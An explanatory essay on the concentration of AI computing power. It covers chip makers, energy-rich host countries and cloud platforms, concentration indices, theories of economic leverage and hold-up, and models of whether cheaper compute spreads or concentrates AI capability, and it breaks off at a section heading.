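# Who controls AI computing power: chip makers, energy-rich hosts and cloud platforms

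## The AI computing chain and the question of who holds power in it

Companies train and run advanced AI systems on specialised processors called AI chips, which they install by the hundred thousand in data centres. This processing power, and the hardware behind it, is usually called compute. By the end of 2025 chip makers had sold AI chips with the computing power of roughly 20 million Nvidia H100 processors, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, and yearly spending on chips and data centres was on course to approach $1 trillion in 2026. Few firms can make the chips, few places can power them quickly, and most users reach the finished systems through a handful of cloud companies. Some people who study this arrangement think control of compute could let a single state or company dominate AI. Others think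 several actors hold partial power and each needs the others.

### One request, followed back through the chain

An insurer's claims staff might type a question into an assistant on the company's internal website. The assistant is an application, ordinary software that adds the insurer's instructions and documents to the question and sends everything to a model. That model could be Claude, from the US company Anthropic, a frontier developer, meaning one that trains models at or near the highest current capability. The insurer can buy access to Claude without dealing with Anthropic, through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, as over 100,000 customers do by Anthropic's count. Amazon then runs the machines. Epoch AI notes that in a similar arrangement, where Microsoft's cloud hosts OpenAI's models, OpenAI takes a share of the revenue but has no operational control over the hardware.

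Amazon's software passes the request to a data centre, possibly Project Rainier in Indiana. That campus is full of Amazon's own Trainium2 chips, and Anthropic does much of its computing there. Epoch AI estimates that a typical AI data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because the servers, the network and the building also consume power.

The chip mostly does multiplication. A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and the chip runs the request through them to produce each fragment of the answer. The parameters sit in stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor. Because the chip fetches them again for each fragment, memory speed often limits how fast the model can answer. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory.

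Amazon designs its Trainium2 chip but owns no factory that could make it. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes it instead, and has "almost a monopoly", according to the data-analytics professor Daswin De Silva in Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works*. TSMC prints circuits onto silicon with lithography machines, and it buys the machines for the finest patterns from a single supplier, the Dutch firm ASML. A step like this, which others need and cannot replace soon, is a chokepoint because its holder can deny them access. ASML in turn buys its mirrors from Zeiss in Germany, though most accounts of the chain stop at ASML.

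The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (2025), a background note for competition authorities, examines much the same supply chain, from chips and their inputs to data centres, cloud services and connectivity. The OECD finds that each level often has only a few suppliers, that demand often exceeds supply, and that firms increasingly own or invest in businesses at several levels.

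Three kinds of actor recur along the chain. A hardware leader dominates a step in making the chips, as TSMC does in fabrication. An energy-rich host is a country or region, such as the United Arab Emirates, that attracts data centres because it can supply large amounts of power quickly. A platform mediator is a company that gives others access to compute or models, as Amazon does for the insurer.

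Many firms fit more than one description. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, runs a cloud and trains the Gemini models, which it builds into its search engine. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* warns that firms with this reach can favour their own products and make it costly for customers to leave. Yet Google still relies on TSMC to make its chips. Developers that use several suppliers can also depend on TSMC, though less visibly. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia and sells it through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so no one chip designer or cloud can easily shut it down, but TSMC makes all three families of chip.

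### Training, inference and the H100-equivalent

The insurer's question uses compute for inference, which is running a finished model for users. Training is the earlier process that produces the model. The developer feeds it enormous amounts of data and adjusts its parameters after each batch, for weeks or months, on many thousands of closely linked chips. Developers also use a lot of compute on experiments that never become products. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI used roughly half its 2025 compute for inference and half for research and training, which had taken the larger share in 2024. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to use compute as leverage, because cutting off inference hurts current customers immediately, while cutting off training hurts the next year's model.

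Chips differ greatly in power, so a bare count of them says little. Analysts therefore convert each stock of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak speed. The method, as Epoch AI (2026) sets it out, is to divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiply by the number of chips:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit speed of an H100)

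Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. A company that owned those and 500,000 H100s would have 2.8 million H100-equivalents. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses their 16-bit speed instead.

Epoch AI itself acknowledges that the unit is limited because it uses peak specifications, while a chip's real value depends on the task. Two fleets with the same figure can perform quite differently if one has slower memory or poorer links between chips. Electricity is not a good substitute measure either, because newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI's data-centre capacity roughly tripled during 2025, from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, but its compute more than quadrupled by Epoch AI's estimate, from 386,000 to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

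### Owning, hosting, using and having a capable model

"Who has the compute?" can mean several things, and much loose talk about AI power comes from confusing them. For example, Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, owns Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Tennessee, and so the United States, hosts it. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of it, which makes Anthropic the user. The capable model that runs there is Claude, whose parameters Anthropic could copy elsewhere if the lease ended and it could find other machines.

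An AI laboratory can use far more or far less computing power than its company owns. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, used perhaps 1.6 million at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1 million to 2.5 million. The rest served Google's cloud customers and its other products. OpenAI, which owns very little hardware, used about as much as DeepMind and possibly more.

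A country that hosts AI data centres may not fully control them, because the operator's home government may also have a legal claim on them. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that Oxford researchers counted 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large data centres, and found AI chips in only 132 of them, spread across 33 countries. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) used public records to study the nationality of operators in 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. US companies ran 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value, and 56% of the value among projects with a reported AI use. These figures are rough because the researchers could identify no operator for 36% of the value, stopped collecting data in 2024, and used investment as a stand-in for compute. Even so, they give good reason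 to doubt that a country gains control of AI capacity simply by hosting it.

Compute helps a developer train a capable model, but so do data, skilled researchers and better algorithms. Epoch AI cautions that the five developers with the most compute are not necessarily the leaders in model quality. Some developers also release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. A country with modest computing resources can get a capable model this way, though it could serve fewer people with it than a country with more compute.

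### Two measures of concentration

The simpler measure of how far a few firms dominate a market is the combined share of the five largest. If five companies each own 14% of a stock of chips and thirty smaller ones own 1% each, the five-firm share is 5 × 14%, or 70%. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers (the biggest data-centre operators, here Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

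Unlike a five-firm share, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) reflects the firms' relative sizes. It is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20%, which produce an index of 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. A monopoly has the maximum index, 10,000. US competition authorities generally regard a market with an index between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

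In the toy market with five firms at 14%, the index is 5 × 196 + 30 × 1 = 1,010. Suppose instead that one firm has 62%, the next four have 2% each, and the thirty small ones still have 1% each. The five-firm share is still 70%, but the index rises to 3,844 + 16 + 30 = 3,890. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives a more intuitive measure, the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index. That number is about ten in the first market and between two and three in the second.

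Both measures are seriously limited because they cover only one layer at a time. In a chain of three layers with a different monopolist in each, the index is 10,000 in every layer, yet no monopolist can serve a single user without the other two. If each layer instead had five equal firms, the index would be only 2,000, indicating much less concentration, even if all the firms answered to one government that could direct the whole chain.

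### A single hegemon or layered influence

A single hegemon would be one state or company able to direct the development and use of advanced AI against the wishes of everyone else. The nearest idea in the older literature is the singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. The concept is broader than a hegemon, since a democratic world republic would qualify, and so might a moral code that everyone came to obey. But a singleton could also form in a way that closely fits the idea of a hegemon, if an agency with a decisive lead in AI used its superiority to stop others from catching up. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that some singleton would eventually form. *What is a Singleton?*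 does not discuss chips or data centres, so it leaves open whether control of computing power could give anyone such a lead.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power. He compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. The essay proposes that democracies share chips and chip-making machines among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from that denial. Power would stay divided among the coalition's members, since they would be sovereign states, but a country outside it might see little difference between the coalition and a hegemon.

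In the rival picture, layered influence, different actors control different layers of the chain, and none can direct AI without the consent of others. *The AI Balance of Power*, by Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, describes middle powers that are betting on something like this. These governments, among them the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states, hope to gain an advantage in some part of the chain, such as energy or chips, and so depend less on Washington and Beijing. Segal calls today's AI world bipolar, with about 75% of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters in the United States and 15% in China as of May 2025. He is unsure that the middle powers can succeed. If frontier models continue to need huge amounts of power and capital, and if AI begins to speed up its own development, they may never catch up.

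A firm or country that controls one layer therefore has a veto only until the others can replace what it supplies, and a leader whose advantage compounds may need their cooperation only briefly. The balance of power also depends on whether one counts firms or states. The five largest hyperscalers are all American, and rivalry among them restrains the US government only if they are free to refuse its demands. Segal finds no settled balance between the government and these companies, and cites the dispute in which the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk while US forces were using Claude in operations in Iran.

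Who holds this power matters to the study of catastrophic risk because a mistake could be permanent. When an ordinary state turns tyrannical, rivals may overtake it, its people can emigrate, and ideas filter in from abroad. Bostrom points out that none of these checks would work under a bad singleton, which might also have the surveillance to last indefinitely. Amodei fears a sudden seizure of power by a government whose automated weapons obey orders that soldiers would refuse. An earlier essay of his, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), ranks AI companies as "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments, partly because they control large data centres. Divided power could also lead to disaster. Bostrom's main argument for a singleton is that many independent powers may be unable to stop an arms race that endangers them all, but he warns in the same paper that an attempt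 to impose a singleton by force, or to prevent one, could itself do great harm.

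## Theories of how control of one layer becomes influence over others

Whoever controls one layer of the computing chain may gain a veto over everyone else's AI or only a good profit margin. Political scientists and economists worked out much of the explanation for this difference by studying bank payments, trade between large and small countries, and oil.

### Hubs and the states that control them

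In *Weaponised interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how economic networks become concentrated. A bank that joins a payment system wants the one its partners already use, and a company that runs a network saves money by routing traffic through a few large exchanges. Each newcomer makes the popular hubs more popular, until most traffic passes through a handful of them. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency, but a government with authority over one can use it to coerce others, which Farrell and Newman call weaponised interdependence.

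A government can use its control of a hub in two ways. In the chokepoint effect, it denies an adversary access to the hub or punishes those who use it. In the panopticon effect, it collects the information that flows through the hub. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people could watch all the rest.

Both effects require a government to have physical or legal jurisdiction over a hub that others cannot easily avoid. If the important hubs lie in several countries, those countries' governments have to cooperate. A government also needs suitable institutions. For the chokepoint effect, it must have the legal power to make private companies refuse service and an agency that can enforce the order. For the panopticon effect, it must be able to obtain companies' data and make sense of it.

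Farrell and Newman compare SWIFT, the service banks use to send each other payment instructions, with the internet. SWIFT grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. When the United States and its allies agreed, they could both collect SWIFT's data and shut banks out. Although SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, the European Union could do little with it alone, partly because the EU had no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office. On the internet, US intelligence agencies gathered vast amounts of data from American companies, but Washington had no institution that could make those companies cut other countries off. The size of the US economy cannot explain why the government could use SWIFT both to collect data and to exclude others, but could use the internet only to collect data. However, two cases are a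 small sample, and neither involves hardware.

*The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) applies the theory to AI and calls compute "almost a textbook case" of both effects, but this seems too broad because the layers offer governments different kinds of influence. A cloud provider handles its customers' work directly, so it can gather information about them as well as refuse them service, and its home government may be able to demand some of that information. A maker of lithography machines can refuse a sale, but it learns almost nothing about the models that eventually run on the chips. Hardware leaders therefore mostly offer a government the chokepoint effect, while platform mediators are a better source of the panopticon effect.

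### Four tests of leverage

A central position does not by itself tell us how much its holder can demand. The economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, treat power as the ability to make someone take a costly action that they would otherwise avoid. The target will comply only if that leaves it no worse off than refusing would. The most that anyone can extract with a threat to cut off supply is therefore:

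largest concession = value to the target of keeping the supply − value to the target of going without it

Suppose a data-centre company earns $100 million a year with the leading designer's chips and could earn $70 million with the next best chips. The designer could then extract concessions worth up to $30 million a year. If the next best chips would bring in only $10 million, the limit rises to $90 million, even if the designer's market share is unchanged.

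The formula ignores what the threat would cost the party that carries it out. Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, includes this cost in a definition of a true chokepoint. One country or a close coalition must have a near monopoly, the target must have no substitute in the short term, and the holder must be able to cause serious pain with little harm to itself. Fishman also describes the United States and China as vulnerable to each other, so either can expect an answer in kind. Together these ideas give four tests of leverage:

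1. How soon can the target find a substitute?
2. How much does it lose in the meantime?
3. What does the user of the lever lose?
4. Can the target retaliate at another layer?

Market share is a poor guide to how hard a supplier is to replace. In January 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its medical masks from China, and when Beijing curbed exports, masks ran short. But masks are easy to make, and within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. A rare-earth mine, by contrast, typically takes nine years to reach production. Advanced chips are closer to rare earths than to masks because, as *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out, manufacturers cannot quickly qualify a new supplier or process. The same paper warns that a second chip designer adds little security if both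 designers use the same factory.

The loss in the meantime can be huge even when the missing input is cheap. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, shows that a rise in an input's price raises the cost of the product in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If a metal accounts for 0.1% of a chip's cost, doubling its price makes the chip only 0.1% more expensive. But if the manufacturer cannot get the metal, it cannot make the chip. Akimitsu's example is gallium; China produces about 99% of the world's primary supply. The holder of such an input gains far more leverage by threatening to stop delivery than by raising the price.

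Fishman illustrates the cost to the user with Chinese rare earths. In 2024, China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and the magnets made from them. Researchers at the US Geological Survey estimate that a 30% cut in America's supply of just one, neodymium, would cost the US economy more than $600 billion. This compares China's actual export earnings with a modelled American loss, and it leaves out whatever China would lose if Washington retaliated.

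A target's ability to retaliate depends on what else it controls. The United States leads in chip design and cloud services, but it relies on Asian companies for fabrication, memory and packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into a working unit. A country that supplies one of these can withhold it in return, while a country that only buys finished AI services has to find leverage outside the supply chain.

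### Three monopolies in a row

Firms at different layers usually care more about making money from each other than about controlling each other. A standard economic analysis, which Akimitsu traces to a 1950 paper by Joseph Spengler, covers the case where each layer has its own monopolist.

Suppose customers buy 100 − P units of an AI service at price P, and no company in the supply chain has any costs. A single owner of the whole chain earns P × (100 − P). This is highest at a price of 50, where the owner sells 50 units and earns 2,500.

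Now suppose the chain is split among a chip maker, a cloud company and a model developer, each a monopolist. The chip maker sets its price first, the cloud company adds a margin, and the developer sets the final price, P. We work backwards from the developer. If it pays w for each unit of cloud service, it earns (P − w) × (100 − P), which is highest when P is halfway between w and 100. Given this, the cloud company's best price is halfway between the chip price and 100. The chip maker, anticipating both, charges 50. The cloud company then charges 75 and the developer charges 87.5, at which customers buy only 12.5 units. The chip maker earns 50 × 12.5 = 625, the cloud company 25 × 12.5 = 312.5, and the developer 12.5 × 12.5 = 156.25.

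| Structure of the chain | Final price | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Three monopolists | 87.5 | 12.5 | Chips 625; cloud 312.5; developer 156.25 |
| Cloud and developer merge | 75 | 25 | Chips 1,250; merged firm 625 |
| Chip monopoly, competition at the other layers | 50 | 50 | Chips 2,500; others 0 |

The three monopolists together earn about 1,094, less than half of what a single owner would earn, and their customers pay much more. Each firm adds its own margin and ignores the sales that the others lose as a result. Economists call this double marginalization, though here there are three margins rather than two.

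The firms share the profit unequally because they commit to prices one after another. If the developer could fix its margin first and leave the others to adjust, it would earn the 625. If all three set their margins at once, each would choose 25 and earn 625, at a final price of 75. A hardware leader is therefore in a strong position if it can announce a price and stick to it, but it may not be if it faces a huge customer that can dictate terms.

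Integration is attractive because a merged firm stops adding margins to its own inputs. If the chip maker, cloud company and developer all merged, their combined profit would rise by about 1,406. If only the cloud company and developer merged, their joint profit would rise from 469 to 625, but the chip maker's would double to 1,250 even though it took no part. Firms can sometimes get these gains without merging. The chip maker could supply chips at cost in return for a large fixed fee, if the parties could agree on the fee and trust each other to keep to the deal.

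In the last row of the table, a chip monopolist takes the whole 2,500 without owning any other layer, because competition drives profit at the other layers to zero. Each layer therefore gains when the others become more competitive. A chip maker has reason to support many clouds and developers, and a developer has reason to buy several kinds of chip.

A firm with high profits also loses more when it cuts off supply. If the chip maker in the three-firm chain stops selling, it loses 625, more than the other two firms lose together. A government that orders the stoppage bears that loss only indirectly, so it may be more willing than the company to stop sales.

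The example greatly simplifies the real industry by leaving out rivals, costs and bargaining and by placing firms in a single line. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that the AI industry is better understood as a network than as a line or a tree. Anthropic buys three families of chip, so it can resist any one designer's margin more easily than the developer in the example.

### Hold-up and the obsolescing bargain

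Prices in the example stay fixed once the firms set them, but in practice one side may change the terms after the other has spent money it cannot recover. Economists call this hold-up. Suppose an oil company is considering a $10 billion field that will earn $2 billion a year after running costs. Before construction, the host government has to offer terms that would let the company recover its $10 billion. Once the wells exist, the company is better off staying for $100 million a year than leaving with nothing, so the government can demand most of the $2 billion.

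In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon named this pattern the obsolescing bargain. A foreign company has the most bargaining power before it invests, when it can still go elsewhere. The terms it won at that stage become obsolete as it commits capital that it can't easily withdraw. Governments in oil and mining countries repeatedly used their growing power to raise taxes, rewrite contracts or nationalise operations.

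An energy-rich host might hope to gain leverage over foreign companies once they have built data centres there. The companies cannot move the buildings, cooling systems and grid connections they paid for, so the host can charge more for power or threaten to seize the site. But unlike an oil field, a data centre relies on chips that fall behind within a few years, and the host has to get replacements from a foreign supplier whose government can forbid the sale. The host's bargaining position therefore improves when the chips arrive and weakens as they age.

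This makes seizure less tempting, though it may still be rational. For example, a host might collect $500 million a year in taxes and electricity payments. If it seized chips that would be worth $2 billion a year to it for three more years, it would gain $6 billion, as much as it would otherwise collect in twelve years (ignoring interest). A government that hopes to buy new chips for decades would probably leave the site alone. A government that expects a war, or thinks AI will settle the balance of power within three years, might seize it. It would also need a model to run on the chips, such as an open-weight one, because the owner of a closed model could delete its parameters from the machines.

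Hold-up can also work against the host. If a government sinks its own capital into power stations and transmission lines for one tenant, that tenant can demand cheaper electricity when the contract comes up for renewal. The government is less vulnerable if others nearby can use the power.

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of the oil comparison. It examines British and American oil companies in the twentieth-century Middle East. Early contracts, called concessions, gave the companies exclusive rights to land. The companies also devised complicated royalty formulas, which in Iran turned disputes over who should control the oil into technical arguments about payment. A 1962 United Nations resolution declared that peoples have permanent sovereignty over their natural resources, and in the 1970s new kinds of contract replaced the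 concessions.

The producing countries gained ownership through nationalisation, much as the obsolescing bargain would predict, but they gained control more slowly because they still depended on foreign expertise. The companies had mostly trained local workers to operate particular suppliers' machinery, while engineering and research stayed abroad. Some governments could not examine the companies' operations well enough to exercise more than token authority over them.

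Yew and colleagues see a similar danger in the "sovereign AI" that technology companies now sell to governments. Nvidia has trained over 100,000 developers in India, and its guide to building sovereign models relies heavily on its NeMo software. NeMo has an open-source version, but commercial use requires a licence, starting at $4,500 per chip per year. A country could own the data centre and still find that its engineers know only one company's tools. The evidence comes largely from history and from the companies' publicity, including Nvidia's blog posts. It makes continued dependence plausible but does not measure what switching would cost a country.

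Energy-rich hosts also start from a weaker bargaining position than oil states did. Oil companies had to go where the oil was, whereas AI companies can choose among many places with enough electricity. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the foreign AI company also presents itself as the supplier of the valuable resource rather than its buyer. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, adds that a country may be able to use leverage such as cheap energy only once, because providers will then look for other suppliers. Ereli is more hopeful and thinks that hosting gives middle powers something to negotiate with. That is probably right while electricity is scarce and new sites are slow to build, and the Gulf states are relying on it.

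### When dependence is unequal

The main objection to the idea of layered influence, which relies on each layer needing the others, is that two parties can need each other very unequally. The economist Albert Hirschman made this point in 1945, after watching Germany use trade to put pressure on its smaller neighbours before the Second World War. Suppose a small country sends half its exports to a large one, and those goods make up 2% of the large country's imports. If trade stops, both lose, but only the small country faces a crisis. Similarly, a chip maker may need the world's data centres to buy its products, yet have so many customers that it could drop any one host without much trouble.

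Farrell and Newman directed this objection at liberal scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expected dependence in global networks to be mutual and to become less unequal as new connections formed. Farrell and Newman reply that large hubs tend to last. Few users move to a better rival until many agree to move together, and governments may obstruct the move. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a study of Hungary's electric-vehicle battery industry, notes that whoever controls a hub loses leverage when those who depend on it diversify, and therefore resists their attempts to do so.

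Defenders of layered influence can answer that unequal dependence does not give the stronger party command over the weaker one. The weaker party can make coercion damaging to the stronger one, and it may not need to diversify much to become considerably safer. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2024) estimates that a dominant country's power rises disproportionately as it approaches control of an input's entire supply.

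The demand curve from the monopoly example shows why. If the service were free, customers would use 100 units and get a total benefit of 5,000. If a supplier of half the units cut them off, they would lose only 1,250, because they would give up their least valuable uses first. They would lose 4,050 if the supplier provided 90% of the units, and the full 5,000 if it provided all of them. Getting the first tenth of supply from elsewhere therefore reduces the possible loss by 950, while replacing the original supplier's last tenth reduces it by just 50. Chips fit this smooth curve imperfectly, since any number of processors is useless without memory. The 2024 estimates also cover whole economies, with financial services as the main application, so they do not show how much chip supply a country would need to secure.

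Coercion also gives its targets a reason to reduce their dependence. After the United States cut the Chinese company ZTE off from its suppliers, China's government rethought its reliance on foreign chip makers. Chinese officials drew a similar lesson from American financial sanctions on Russia in 2014, according to Fishman, and launched their own payment system the next year. It now has about 1,700 participating institutions, which could matter in an emergency, but after a decade it remains far smaller than SWIFT. Diversification seems to protect well against permanent domination but poorly against a rival that needs only a few years of advantage.

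### How several layers could become one

Even this limited protection assumes that different actors control the layers. One company could control several through vertical integration. The monopoly example gives the innocent reason to integrate, which is to avoid adding a separate profit margin at each layer, but integration also reduces what a company loses by refusing to supply a rival. An independent chip maker that stops supplying a developer loses a customer, but one that also develops models may gain more by winning that developer's users than it loses in chip sales. Economists call this foreclosure, the use of control over a bottleneck to keep rivals out of a neighbouring market.

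Marciniak (2026) argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that leaving an integrated firm is hard because customers have fitted their data, security procedures and staff skills to its products. But no company yet spans the whole chain, and even Google relies on TSMC.

A state can combine layers without owning any of them if it has jurisdiction over the companies that do. In *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) argue that a dominant country's power comes from its ability to coordinate threats across separate economic relationships. Suppose a foreign firm would gain 10 by defying Washington, but would lose 4 if it were cut off from American chips, and the same for cloud services and for models. No single supplier could make it obey, but a government that could order all three to cut it off would threaten a loss of 12, and the firm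 would give in. The firm also could not play the suppliers off against each other, because all three would answer to the same authority.

In one small example from 2026, US controls on some of Anthropic's models cut off access for customers on several major cloud platforms at the same time. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) explains that the choice of cloud made no difference because the legal duty fell on Anthropic as the supplier. Farrell and Newman had found that Washington could monitor others on the internet but lacked the institutions to cut them off. That gap evidently did not protect these customers.

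Competition among companies can hide this kind of concentration. Akimitsu calculates a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of around 500 for the developers of frontier models, equivalent to about twenty competitors of equal size. When Akimitsu groups the same developers by country, the index for 2026 rises to about 5,500, equivalent to fewer than two equal competitors, though this figure covers only part of the year and 23 models.

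American jurisdiction over the factories is much weaker. To control the whole chain, Washington would need the cooperation of the Netherlands for lithography, Taiwan for fabrication and South Korea for much of the memory. Each could refuse, and each has something valuable to withhold. But all three depend on American technology, and Taiwan and South Korea also depend on American military support, so Washington could make the same joint threats against them.

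## Models of whether more computing power concentrates AI capability or spreads it

A threat to cut off chips is much weaker if the target can soon train the same model with a tenth as many. Some training costs have fallen even faster. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Cheaper training lets more developers build a given model, but it also lets the richest ones build more capable models with the money they already spend.

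### Access and performance effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate these two consequences with a short formal model. A developer spends i dollars on training compute. Hardware turns the dollars into a number of operations, f_h(i), and algorithms turn the operations into performance, p, such as accuracy on a test:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

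Both functions improve over time. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years, and that the operations needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these rates would cut the cost of reaching a given accuracy by a factor of about 3.6 each year. A given level of performance therefore gets cheaper, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and a given budget buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

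Their curves have no numbers, so the ones here are invented to show how the model works. Suppose a frontier developer spends $1 billion on training, a mid-sized company $10 million and a university group $100,000, and their budgets stay fixed. Efficiency rises tenfold every two years. Performance rises by one point each time spending multiplied by efficiency grows tenfold.

| Year | Frontier developer | Mid-sized company | University group |
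|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| 6 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| 8 | 13 | 11 | 9 |
| 10 | 14 | 12 | 10 |

If a model needs a score of 10 to find serious software flaws unaided, the frontier developer reaches that score in year 2, the company in year 6 and the university group in year 10. By year 10, the frontier developer has reached 14. Because it spends a hundred times as much as the company, it always stays two points, or four years, ahead. If efficiency rose tenfold every year instead, the lead would still be two points but only two years.

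Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous abilities to appear first in the largest developers' models and then spread. The delay could let a leader find and fix software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models. They doubt this would work as well in biology, where an attacker may have the advantage even with a worse model. A leader could also use the time to stop others from catching up, which is how Bostrom thought a singleton might form.

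The frontier developer benefits from its lead only while extra performance remains useful. Handwritten-digit classifiers passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a better one would hardly help anyone. In the example, if scores above 11 added nothing, the frontier developer would stop gaining in year 4, the company would catch up in year 8 and the university group in year 12. This ceiling probably differs by task, so a small country might soon have all the translation it needs and still be years behind in cyberwarfare.

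A developer may keep its customers after losing its technical lead because of what economists call winner-take-all effects, such as the cost of leaving integrated products like Google's. If moving to an equally good rival would cost an insurer $1 million, the rival has to offer savings of more than $1 million to win the contract. A small lead can also be very valuable in direct contests. A trading firm with a slightly faster model can take most of the profit, and a small lead may matter as much in some military uses.

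The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone shares the same improvements, and that developers use only models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 in 2023. In the example, that increase would add 1.3 points to its lead over anyone whose budget did not change. OpenAI published the architecture and training methods of GPT-2 but almost nothing about GPT-4's. When developers keep better algorithms secret, they still benefit from the performance effect, but the access effect is delayed until the algorithms leak or others discover them independently.

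Paid access and open-weight models spread AI capability by letting people use systems they could never afford to train. Only open weights give users much independence, because a company that sells access can withdraw it.

### Fixed costs and the number of developers

Whether rivals can keep spending enough to stay near the frontier depends on what they can earn. Korinek and Vipra (2024) explain in *Concentrating Intelligence* that a developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it, and then pays a small amount for each request. Suppose training costs $130 million, an estimate they cite for the compute behind Google's Gemini Ultra. Suppose answering requests costs $10 per million tokens, the fragments of text that models process, about what OpenAI charged in late 2024. A developer that sells a trillion tokens has an average cost of $140 per million. One that sells 100 trillion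 has an average cost of $11.30 per million, so it can charge far less and still make a profit.

The same model can also write code, plan holidays and check contracts, so a developer can enter many markets without paying for a new model each time. An earlier version of the study, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), described forces pushing towards a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. It suggested that governments might have to regulate the most advanced developers like public utilities.

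However, the cost advantage shrinks as the market grows. A developer that sold 1,000 trillion tokens would pay $10.13 per million, not much less than $11.30. Training costs lead to monopoly only if they are high compared with what customers will pay.

Suppose customers together pay developers $100 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and each developer must spend $10 billion a year to keep up with the frontier. The market can support ten developers. Now suppose the cost of keeping up triples every year, which is about the historical growth rate that Korinek and Vipra cite for spending on frontier training, while the $100 billion surplus doubles every year. The market can then support six developers after one year, four after two, two after three and one after four. If the surplus also triples every year, the market can still support ten.

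Korinek and Vipra do not know whether costs or demand will grow faster. Demand has recently grown fast. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending over the whole year.

Competition also increased after the 2023 version of the study, when GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI reached third place on a popular leaderboard within 17 months of its founding, and users preferred the top model to the fourth only about 58% of the time. Prices barely covered running costs. This evidence suggests that a monopoly was not imminent, but Korinek and Vipra warn that social networks and other digital platforms went through similar years of heavy losses before a few winners emerged.

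AI models mostly lack the network effects of payment systems and social networks, since one ChatGPT user gains little when another signs up. Developers do learn from user data, but Korinek and Vipra do not consider it the main source of better models. Habit may matter more, since people tend to stay with the assistant they know.

The assumption of low running costs also looks weaker than it did in 2023. Inference took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and its cost grows with the number of customers. This reduces the largest developer's cost advantage, but a new competitor needs many chips to serve its users as well as to train its model. Anyone content with last year's performance can avoid most of the training cost, or all of it by using an open-weight model. The case for natural monopoly is therefore strongest for frontier models and weak for those behind the frontier.

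### How two developers could come to use most AI compute

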